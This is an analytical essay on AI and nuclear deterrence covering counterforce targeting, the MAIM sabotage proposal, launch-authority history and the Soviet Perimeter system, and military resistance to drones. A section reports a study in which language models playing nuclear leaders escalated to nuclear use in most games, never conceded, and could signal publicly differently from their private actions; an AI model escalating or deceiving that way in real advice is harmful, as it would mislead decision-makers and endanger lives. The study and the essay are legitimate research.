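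Critics of Waltz doubt that fear makes everyone so careful. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of his debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan, argues that crises between nuclear powers become contests in risk-taking that reward the side that seems more willing to continue. A government might then automate some conventional responses to show that it wouldn't back down. Sagan himself objects that armed forces, left to themselves, may not build missiles that can survive an attack.

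### Could AI find the missiles?

In the 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter raised the problem of whether a state's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he called the requirements for deterrence "stringent" and said that owning nuclear weapons was not enough. A *counterforce* attack is meant to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them.

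Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have made the most influential recent argument that such attacks are becoming easier. In *The End of MAD?* (2006) they modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and found that it could plausibly destroy the whole Russian long-range arsenal. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) explains why they think technology favours the attacker. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about an 80% chance in 2017. Small gains in accuracy have large effects. If a warhead has a 50% chance of landing close enough to destroy a silo, halving its typical miss distance raises the chance to about 94%.

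Accuracy is little use against a target nobody can find, so states put missiles on trucks and submarines. Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and faster data processing are now exposing these too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that advanced AI could end a state's ability to retaliate by making the ocean "transparent", pinpointing every mobile launcher, or running a missile defence that stopped any missiles that survived a first strike. They offer these as possibilities and don't show how AI would achieve them.

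An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's launchers to prevent retaliation. The table assumes that there are 100 hidden launchers with one missile each, and that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives | Chance that nothing gets through if defences stop half the survivors' missiles |
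|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 0.6% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 8% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

If each strike succeeds or fails independently, even an attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each launcher would almost always leave some of a large force intact. But that independence is doubtful, because one breakthrough might expose every launcher at once, or one unnoticed trick might hide many of them. An attacker couldn't find out which was true without starting a nuclear war.

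Finding a mobile launcher is also easier than hitting it. Suppose a warhead takes 15 minutes to arrive and destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. In that time, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could get up to 10 kilometres from where a satellite saw it, so it could be anywhere in an area about 11 times what one warhead covers. If the sighting is already an hour old at launch, the area is nearly 280 times what one warhead covers. Roads narrow the search, but the attacker still needs almost continuous tracking of every launcher. AI can search satellite images much faster than people can, but that doesn't help if no satellite has photographed the launcher recently.

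In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces flew more than a thousand strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles and their support sites, but a survey for the US Air Force found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but so has the ability to deceive them. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI may help states hide their forces as much as it helps others find them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list AI-generated deception as a possible weapon.

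Submarines are even harder to find. Light and most radio waves don't travel far in seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and a quiet submarine may be audible only at short range. If each sensor could hear one from 10 kilometres away, covering a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take about 3,200 sensors, which the other side could look for and destroy. AI can pick out fainter sounds, but it can't recover a signal the sensors never received. But Austin Long and Brendan Green showed in 2015 that the United States had tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War much better than most scholars had assumed, so a country with noisy submarines and few routes to the open ocean has more reason to worry that its submarines could be found.

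Missile defence has the worst record. By the end of 2023, the American system against long-range missiles had hit its target in a little over half of its intercept tests, and it had only 44 interceptors. Attackers can add cheap decoys that travel alongside the warheads in space. AI might learn to tell decoys from warheads, but it wouldn't increase the number of interceptors.

There is no public evidence that any country can reliably track all of a major rival's mobile missiles and submarines, but this is only slightly reassuring, because a country that could would keep it secret. Governments do seem worried. China roughly doubled its arsenal between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads, and Russia has developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and torpedo meant to get around American defences. Such programmes help to restore second-strike capability, which suggests that a nuclear power afraid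 of a rival's AI can respond more directly by expanding or improving its arsenal than by automating its army. It might also be tempted to launch faster, which raises the separate question of who may order a launch.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a second kind of deterrence is forming around AI itself. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other no matter which strikes first.

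A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI project. It could then secretly tamper with the AI's training, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre, built to escape such attacks, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They believe rivals are already in this position and only need to recognize it. To keep it stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which attacks count as more serious than others, and letting AI inspectors check sites without revealing the sites' secrets.

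Critics have questioned almost every part of the comparison with MAD. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that states can't observe a rival's progress well enough to know when to act. A data centre training a dangerous system may look like one that runs a chatbot, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. Soon after the proposal was published, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that the standoff would be as stable as its proponents hoped. Sabotage might also delay a rival only briefly, since developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere.

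MAD is stable because retaliatory forces are hard to destroy, so striking first gains little. MAIM lacks this source of stability because it works only if data centres are easy to destroy, which rewards whoever acts early. This is the most dangerous case in Jervis's table of the security dilemma, the one in which offence has the advantage and nobody can tell a threatening project from a harmless one.

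MAIM also assumes that a rival with vastly better AI would threaten a nuclear power's survival. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue others without disturbing the nuclear balance, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn that balance. A rival's subnuclear dominance would bring about a nuclear power's decline. The rival would threaten its survival only by gaining a strategic monopoly or by losing control of its AI, and nuclear forces cannot deter a loss of control.

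The second assumption is that a state can attack a nuclear power's data centres without provoking nuclear war. This may be true of covert sabotage, which resembles the low-level conflict Snyder described. It is much less certain for missile strikes, particularly if the owner thinks the data centre is vital to its future. The proposal works only if deterrence is too weak to protect data centres but strong enough to keep the fight over them from spreading.

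MAIM would do little to stop states from delegating decisions to the AI they already have. Putting today's software in charge of a brigade wouldn't give a rival a reason to attack a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to strengthen their forces with AI, and predict that a modern force without it "would be outmatched". They also want people to keep meaningful control of command. If the standoff held, though, it would delay the most capable systems, which generals would have the best reason to trust.

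### Countries without nuclear protection

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, around 35 more have a nuclear ally committed to defend them, and about 150 have neither. An ally's promise is also a weaker deterrent than a country's own weapons. Waltz thinks it works only if the attacker believes the ally sees its own vital interests at stake, and only against outside threats, not rebellions. The promise may also not cover disputed land, where most modern seizures of territory happen. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz described Japan as increasingly unsure of its American guarantee and expected it to want nuclear weapons eventually, but it still has none more than 25 years later.

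Countries without nuclear protection still face a danger of elimination that nuclear powers have mostly escaped, although this danger has been small since 1945. Whether delegating decisions to AI would help them depends on the enemy. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz says that building a conventional defence against the United States "is impossible". If so, a country that fears an American invasion would gain more from a nuclear weapon or a powerful ally than from automating its army. Delegation could matter more against a neighbour of similar strength, or a larger one without overwhelming superiority, such as Russia in Ukraine. In such wars, a modest improvement in fighting might decide how much territory a country keeps, and the country would have no nuclear threat of its own to limit its losses.

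## Why nuclear powers kept humans in charge of launch

A nuclear power that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can plan to fire them before the enemy's warheads land. This policy, *launch on warning*, gives a leader only minutes to decide, and a leader who decides too late could lose all the country's land-based missiles. If rivalry forces states to let machines make any decision, it should have forced them to automate this one. But as far as outsiders know, leaders have kept *launch authority*, the right and the technical ability to order the use of nuclear weapons, for themselves and the officers they choose. The Soviet Union came closest to giving launch authority to a machine, but its system worked only after people had switched it on.

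### From detection to decision

A missile from a Russian silo takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The times below are rough because the real ones are secret and depend on where the president is.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missile's engine |
| 1–4 | Officers at a warning centre check the signal and report how confident they are |
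| 4–10 | Military staff find the president, connect senior advisers by phone and explain the options |
| 10–16 | The president decides |
| 16–21 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order, and missile crews check the order and turn their keys |
| About 30 | The first warheads land |

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide. This schedule has nine minutes to spare, but a careful president might use them waiting for radar, which usually doesn't detect the missiles until at least ten minutes after launch. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in ten to fifteen minutes, possibly before the president had decided.

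Software could replace everything that happens between the first minute and the sixteenth, and saving those 15 minutes would be useful to both of the largest nuclear powers. In 2012, the United States and Russia each still had about 1,000 warheads on missiles that crews could launch with about 15 minutes of warning (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012). *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a description of Russia's arsenal, explains that Moscow's decision to retaliate also depends mainly on detecting missile launches.

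### Always and never

Nuclear weapons should always work when the country's leader orders their use, and should never go off without that order. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the *always/never dilemma*, because measures that help with one goal often hurt the other. A lock that needs a code from the president stops a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal one if the president is dead. Automatic launching helps with "always", since it doesn't need a living president, a working phone line or a crew willing to turn its keys. But it makes a launch without an order more likely, because nobody is there to notice that a warning is false.

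Automation that can only block launches can also help prevent accidental ones. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, individual Russian missile silos and regiments have sometimes signaled to headquarters that they were in "combat mode", but the main command system could prevent an accidental launch.

A machine that can start a launch is hard to make safe because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the warning system gives a serious false alarm every two years. Then the chance that an alarm is real is about 0.2%. If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, that chance would still be only about 17%, so if the machine launched on every alarm, about five out of six launches would start a nuclear war by mistake.

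### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, someone fed data from an exercise into the live American warning system, and screens at the warning centre in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

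On 3 June 1980, screens at American command posts showed attacking missiles in numbers that changed without any pattern. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers found that the sensors had detected no missiles, and engineers later traced the fault to a computer chip worth less than a dollar. This alarm probably woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, though accounts differ on the date. He was told that 2,200 missiles were coming and was about to phone Carter when another call told him it was a mistake.

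On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. The system had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as missile engines. Petrov kept a false alarm from going up the chain of command as a real attack, but we can't know that he prevented a war. He had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar whatever he said.

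These cases are weaker evidence for human judgement than they seem. A program could have rejected the alarms of 1980 and 1983 by requiring satellites and radar to agree. The 1979 alarm, which people had caused, would have been harder to catch because the exercise data had entered the computers that combined the sensors' reports, but a program that checked each sensor separately might have caught it.

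However, a program that waits for radar loses most of the quarter of an hour that automation was supposed to save. It also makes only the checks its designers thought of, and none had thought of sunlit clouds. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, Bruce Blair, a leading expert on nuclear command, wrote major studies of the danger that a warning failure would set off American missiles. The Pentagon classified one so highly that nobody has yet been able to find it.

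### Perimeter

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. In fact, the Soviet Union was testing Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an American attack had killed its leaders. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, describes how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

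1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message with part of the missiles' unlock codes to a radio station in a bunker, which switches the system on.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If they detect both, the station sends a launch order to special command rockets.
4. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting the order.
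5. The nuclear missiles fire, without any action by their local crews.

Accounts conflict about what happened between the second and third steps. Blair writes that a small team in the bunker carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The journalist David Hoffman, in an interview in Daily Kos (2009), said that three or four duty officers had to go through a checklist to confirm that Soviet leaders had switched the system on, that contact with those leaders had been lost, and that sensors showed nuclear strikes. If all three conditions were met, the officers had the authority to launch. Hoffman said the Soviets also planned a fully automatic version, which they called Dead Hand, but abandoned it as too risky.

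In *Wired*'s account, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the person on duty had even more discretion. It describes launch authority passing to whoever was in the bunker, perhaps a minister or a 25-year-old junior officer, who could then decide whether to press the button.

Soviet insiders also disagree about whether an automatic trigger was built. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a 1993 interview with Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer who said he and his staff had designed one that used seismic, light and radiation sensors. He said two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on a general's advice and it "was never realized". Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry, described the trigger as real. According to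 Rijmenants's (2010) summary of his interview, the sensors could set off the command rockets once leaders had lifted a block.

Surikov and Hoffman probably have the main point right. Akhromeev became head of the General Staff in September 1984, two months before the test. Perimeter went on duty in 1985 and was then only "partially automatic", according to West Hawaii Today (2012). The General Staff may therefore have dropped the automatic trigger while it was still testing the rockets. Blair's version could describe the same bunker as Hoffman's, since an officer following a three-item checklist has little to judge, though unlike a sensor he could still refuse.

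In every version, people had to switch Perimeter on. It responded to nuclear explosions rather than to warnings of an attack, so a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds could not have set it off. It also relieved the pressure to launch quickly. Gizmodo, drawing on the *Wired* account, explains that Perimeter was meant to calm impatient Soviet officers by assuring them that they could still strike back later. The Soviets kept it secret even from their own arms negotiators, so it can't have been meant to frighten the Americans. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on it, described the benefit: "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military" (quoted by History News Network). The Soviet Union therefore automated much of the final stage of a retaliatory launch so that its leaders could take their time deciding whether to launch.

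### Other ways to buy time

Governments found several ways to make sure they could retaliate without having to decide within minutes. Submarine crews at sea can fire days after an attack, and hardened silos and mobile launchers help some land-based missiles survive. Russian leaders who receive a warning can also issue a preliminary command, which makes a launch physically possible without ordering one.

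Retaliation also requires that someone survive to order it. From 1961 to 1990 the United States always kept a command plane in the air with a general on board, who could give the order even if an attack destroyed every command post on the ground. Later, the plane's crew could also launch land-based missiles by radio.

Leaders can also give commanders authority in advance. Blair writes that American commanders had the authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter's sensors looked for nearly the same conditions. The American arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 Blair presumed that they were still in force. Each British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander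 opens the letter only after concluding that this has happened.

Advance authority is also dangerous because it increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war. Blair wanted the United States to revoke it, and pointed out that the American and Russian militaries already held all the codes needed to launch an all-out attack. A president's control of launch therefore depends partly on officers obeying the rules, not only on locks. Even so, an officer with advance authority can doubt what the instruments show, as Petrov did.

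The nuclear case is good evidence that a state can get the performance it needs with humans still deciding. The superpowers needed to be sure they could retaliate more than they needed to decide quickly, and they could buy that assurance with submarines and aircraft. The case is weaker evidence about drones and about poorer nuclear powers. Governments have much less reason to be careful with drones, because a mistaken drone strike, unlike a mistaken nuclear launch, usually can't destroy the country that made it. Submarines are also expensive, so a poorer nuclear power with few missiles and a leader who fears assassination might find automation attractive.

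North Korea's 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law doesn't specify whether a machine would start the strike or officers would follow orders given in advance. Advance orders are more likely, since they need no elaborate sensors, but either method would let Kim Jong Un threaten that North Korea will retaliate even if he is killed.

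### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that these substitutes would soon be inadequate. They wrote that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and military AI were shortening the time between detecting an attack and having to respond, and that the Cold War-era American command system might be too slow for a president to make a considered decision and send out the order. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct a response that leaders had chosen in advance. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed this up as giving AI control of the launch button and noted that it closely resembled the Soviet system. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, rejected the idea of an American Dead Hand.

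The stealthy cruise missile, one of the proposal's own examples, is dangerous because sensors may not detect it, and a computer can't respond to an attack that its sensors miss. If the system waited for the missile to explode, it would add little to the ability to retaliate that US submarines already provide. Very short warning times aren't new, since Soviet submarines could already hit Washington within minutes during the Cold War. Engineers would also have to train the system on simulations, because nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack.

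An automatic system would have one advantage over submarines, because an enemy couldn't hope that the president would hesitate. In experiments, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans have less control. But to gain this credibility, a government would have to tell its enemies about the system and convince them that it couldn't be switched off, which would make a false alarm even more dangerous.

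Lowther and McGiffin repeated their proposal five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They cited China's growing arsenal, Russia's nuclear threats and North Korea's new missiles, and wrote that nobody knows whether the American command system would let a president decide in time. This is a fair concern, but it is also a reason to improve communications and protection for the president, which the United States could do without automating the decision.

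### What governments have promised

In June 2022, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control whatever AI it used, and that summer the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to human control. In its Nuclear Posture Review that October, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

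Congress made a similar principle national policy in the defence act passed in December 2024, under which AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. A 2023 bill to forbid spending on autonomous nuclear launch did not become law. Senator Mark Kelly's two pending bills concern military AI more generally, but Frudd reports that they are also meant to protect human skills. This matters for launch because officers who never assess a warning themselves may lose the ability to catch a false one.

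China's public position in 2026 was that AI should stay under human control. This is more general than its 2024 statement, though the November understanding between Xi and Donald Trump would presumably cover a nuclear launch. Russia doesn't seem to have made a comparable promise about launch. Tang (2026), in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, reports that on 19 November 2026 Russia joined the United States and China in affirming that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three also agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Tang reports no agreement on AI or launch authority.

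These promises were easy to make because they described what the governments were already doing. China's buildup may matter more. The Pentagon expects China's stockpile to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030, Tang writes, and has reported for several years that China is developing the satellites and radars needed for launch on warning. China's leaders would then have only minutes to decide whether to launch, as American and Russian leaders have had for decades, but with far less experience of false alarms.

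### Language models in simulated crises

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and that governments should do this "homework" before a disaster. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) offers some evidence from games in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

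Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random rule sometimes made a nuclear action one to three steps more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the affected model was told that this was an accident. Twelve games had a deadline and nine were open-ended.

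At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a lesser nuclear action it had chosen.

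Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and used nuclear weapons in every one. Launch on warning also has a deadline, so a model that is cautious in an ordinary test might not be cautious with fifteen minutes left.

The game's design explains part of these results. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so the rules rewarded escalation. One leader was described in the prompts as prone to dramatic gestures, and some scenarios included warnings that an opportunity might never come again. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that the deadlines came with different scenarios, and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested.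 He had no human players for comparison. An earlier study he cites, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), compared language models with national security experts in a US–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. If a model recommends escalation whenever time is short, an officer who consults it in a crisis will be advised to escalate when escalation is especially dangerous.

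### AI in warning and planning

Armed forces continue to adopt AI for the work that leads up to a launch decision. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said that AI would help commanders decide faster but must never make the decisions for them. In this advisory role, AI can sort data from satellites and radars, keep communications running and draw up options for a president.

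This kind of advice could make human control more meaningful. If software cut the time needed to check a warning and brief the president from nine minutes to four, the president would have eleven minutes to decide rather than six. But because of that extra time, a government could also keep relying on launch on warning when it might otherwise have taken its missiles off alert.

The greater risk is that humans will approve a launch without checking the warning behind it. A president with only a few minutes to decide can't inspect satellite data, and officers who have seen the software correctly identify hundreds of routine launches may stop inspecting it too. The American promise of 2022 partly addresses this risk, because it requires human involvement in actions critical to informing a decision as well as carrying it out. That protects better against a false alarm if those humans can still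 contact the sensor stations themselves, as the officers in Colorado did in 1979, than if they see only the software's summary.

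## How armed services resist or reshape automation

Armed services have reasons to keep people in jobs that machines could do, and those reasons have little to do with the enemy. An air force promotes people who fly well, mostly on the judgement of older officers who also flew well, and gets much of its budget for buying and flying aircraft. An officer who proposes aircraft without pilots is asking those older officers to make their own skill less valuable.

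RAND analyst Carl Builder described these loyalties in *The Masks of War* (1989), arguing that each American service has a lasting personality that does more than the enemy's forces to explain what the service buys. In his account, the Navy reveres tradition and measures its strength in ships, and the Army measures its strength in people. The Air Force identifies with aircraft and cares more about how advanced they are than how many it has.

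Builder's account implies that a service will welcome automation that supports its core role and resist automation that replaces it. The Navy first deployed Aegis, a missile defence system with an automatic mode, in 1983. The Navy delegates a great deal to Aegis, but the system protects ships and leaves their captains in command, and the Navy built its fleet defences around it.

### Horse cavalry

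Cavalry officers faced the same threat to their skills long before computers. By 1918 machine guns and barbed wire had made mounted charges nearly hopeless on the Western Front. The British army had dropped the lance as a weapon of war in 1903, but it restored it in 1909 and kept it until the late 1920s. In the United States, a 1920 law assigned tanks to the infantry, so when the cavalry got some in the 1930s it called them "combat cars". John Herr, who became chief of cavalry in 1938, accepted more of these vehicles only if he didn't have to give up horse regiments in exchange.

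Keeping some cavalry was reasonable at first. Early tanks moved at walking pace and often broke down, and horsemen still won battles where the front was long and thinly held, as in Palestine in 1918. The case was much weaker by 1940. That July, weeks after German tanks had helped defeat France, the US Army took the tank units away from both the infantry and the cavalry and put them in a separate Armored Force. American cavalrymen made their last mounted charge in the Philippines in January 1942. They scattered the Japanese soldiers in front of them, but the besieged garrison later ate the horses for food. In March, George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, abolished Herr's post as chief of cavalry.

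The delay seems to have done the United States little harm, because it could see other countries defeated before it had to fight. American tank units didn't fight German ones in strength until the winter of 1942–43, more than two years after the Army created the Armored Force. A country bordering Germany would not have had that much time to prepare.

### The Air Force's drone pilots

The US Air Force wanted drones but insisted that officers with pilot training fly them. It took charge of the Predator, a surveillance drone, in the mid-1990s and armed it with missiles in 2001. Its pilots landed their Predators by hand from a control station and sometimes crashed them. The Army, by contrast, let enlisted soldiers operate its drones, and its version of the Predator landed automatically.

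Many drone pilots came from crewed aircraft and saw the posting as a detour. GAO reported in 2014 that most promotion boards since 2006 had promoted drone pilots at below-average rates. Other veterans objected to honouring them. In February 2013 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, created a medal that drone operators could receive, ranked above the Bronze Star. His successor cancelled it two months later.

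Panetta's predecessor, Robert Gates, had pushed for more drones over Iraq and Afghanistan. In April 2008 he said publicly that getting them had been "like pulling teeth". In June he dismissed the Air Force's civilian secretary and its top general, officially because the service had mishandled nuclear weapons. The Air Force could keep roughly a dozen drone patrols in the air around the clock in 2007 and 65 in 2014. Around 2010 it created a career field for drone pilots who had never flown crewed aircraft. Gates supplied the pressure that Posen emphasizes, and the new career field was the kind of change that Rosen thinks makes an innovation last.

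The reform was incomplete. By 2015 drone pilots were leaving faster than the Air Force could train new ones, so it had to cut the patrols to 60 and pay larger bonuses. An American officer usually needs about 25 years to become a general, so the first officers who started out as drone pilots won't reach that rank until the mid-2030s.

Gates believed that the shortage of Predator drones had left troops without surveillance they needed. Nobody can say how many casualties it caused, and it wasn't why the United States failed in Afghanistan. Any harm fell on soldiers on the ground, while the Air Force, which made the decisions, lost very little, and war puts much less pressure on a service when another service suffers for its choices.

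### The Navy's carrier drone

In July 2013 an experimental drone, the X-47B, landed by itself on an American aircraft carrier. The Navy was planning a successor that would gather intelligence and attack targets, and officials and members of Congress argued for years about how stealthy and heavily armed it should be. In April 2015 Ray Mabus, the Navy's civilian secretary, said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy bought.

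The Pentagon decided otherwise in its February 2016 budget, which turned the programme into a refuelling drone, the MQ-25. Carrier fighters were spending roughly a fifth to a third of their flights refuelling other fighters. A drone tanker would free them to fight and let them fly further, so technology that might have replaced the Navy's strike pilots would now support them. Boeing won the contract in 2018, and its prototype first refuelled a fighter in June 2021. In autumn 2026 the Navy was still working to field the aircraft, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*.

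This decision is weaker evidence of resistance than the cavalry example, because senior Pentagon civilians took part in it and the shortage of tankers was real. It hasn't visibly harmed the Navy in war so far. It could in a war with China, whose missiles might force carriers to stay so far away that even refuelled fighters couldn't safely reach their targets. The preference for helping pilots also persists, as the Air Force and the Navy are both developing semi-autonomous drones to fly alongside crewed fighters.

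### When reluctance is good judgement

Officers who resist automation may be right that it won't work in war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay 2023) divides a decision into four parts: gathering data, predicting what the data don't show, judging which outcome is preferable, and acting. Today's AI mostly predicts. A program can estimate the chance of rain, but whether you should carry an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet. As prediction gets easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable. Companies get both from stable institutions, such as common data standards and agreement about the company's goals.

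War often destroys that stability. Wars are rare, so there is little data to learn from, and the enemy hides, bluffs and changes its methods. Politicians and generals on the same side may disagree about what they are fighting for. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out eight conditions for automating a task, and Lindsay considers how each applies to war. Only tolerance for error looks easier to meet in war, and a hostage rescue allows no error. Another condition is that the task shouldn't change quickly, which will be harder to meet if AI makes war faster, as its advocates expect.

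He also revives a 1980s warning from David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising on Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence. Parnas said that military software becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam soldiers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried their computers. A missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs, and engineers couldn't test the system realistically beforehand.

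Recent campaigns are evidence against this pessimism. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, software that directs forces is already in use in Ukraine and Russia. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, but this is weak evidence about delegation because people still fly most of those drones.

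Lindsay expects military AI to work where a problem is stable and well defined, as much of logistics and administration is. By that standard the Navy chose sensibly, because refuelling is nearly the same task every time, unlike attacking a defended target. Predators did well partly because insurgents could rarely shoot them down. Herr's position looks worse, since he kept defending horse cavalry after German tanks had proved effective. One way to tell whether officers resist out of judgement or habit is to ask them in advance what test result would change their minds, and then see whether it does.

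If Lindsay is right, delegating to AI doesn't improve performance in much of command, so rivalry can't force states to delegate there. But he also warns that services and defence contractors stand to gain financially from overselling AI. A service could therefore ask Congress for billions for AI while keeping it out of the cockpit.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is trying to get around this resistance by building an organization whose officers' careers would depend on autonomous systems. In September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems across all the armed forces. He said the existing purchasing system was too slow to do this (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). He also said that civilian leaders can provide urgency but lasting change "must be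 anchored in military command structures", which is close to Rosen's view.

A four-star officer will lead the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach its initial capability by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Each service will also set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army moved first, and on 1 October its acting secretary ordered a new command for autonomous systems and put a single office in charge of buying the most important ones, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

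The services had already lost some control over buying. In the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a 29 June memo, Hegseth put one official in charge of most unmanned systems. That official can order changes to the services' budget requests for these systems, decide when a design is ready for mass production and stop any system from being fielded. The deputy secretary settles disputes about money. But the official has no say in how commanders use the drones, and the services keep most of the money and contracts, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

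The June memo also exempts current major programmes and covers flying drones only up to "group 3", which excludes anything heavier than about 600 kilograms. The MQ-25 and the drones that will fly alongside fighters are far heavier. The services therefore keep control of the aircraft most likely to replace their pilots, although the official controls autonomy software.

The new command could take more from the armed services. It is supposed to have its own personnel, budget, buying powers and career paths, according to *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* (Ryan, 2026). Hegseth said it would become the Pentagon's main buyer of autonomous technology, according to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project*. Trump can create the command himself, but giving it those powers may require a law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with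 weaker buying powers, but the House hasn't agreed to it. The two men preparing the command wrote that if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate any authority he already has.

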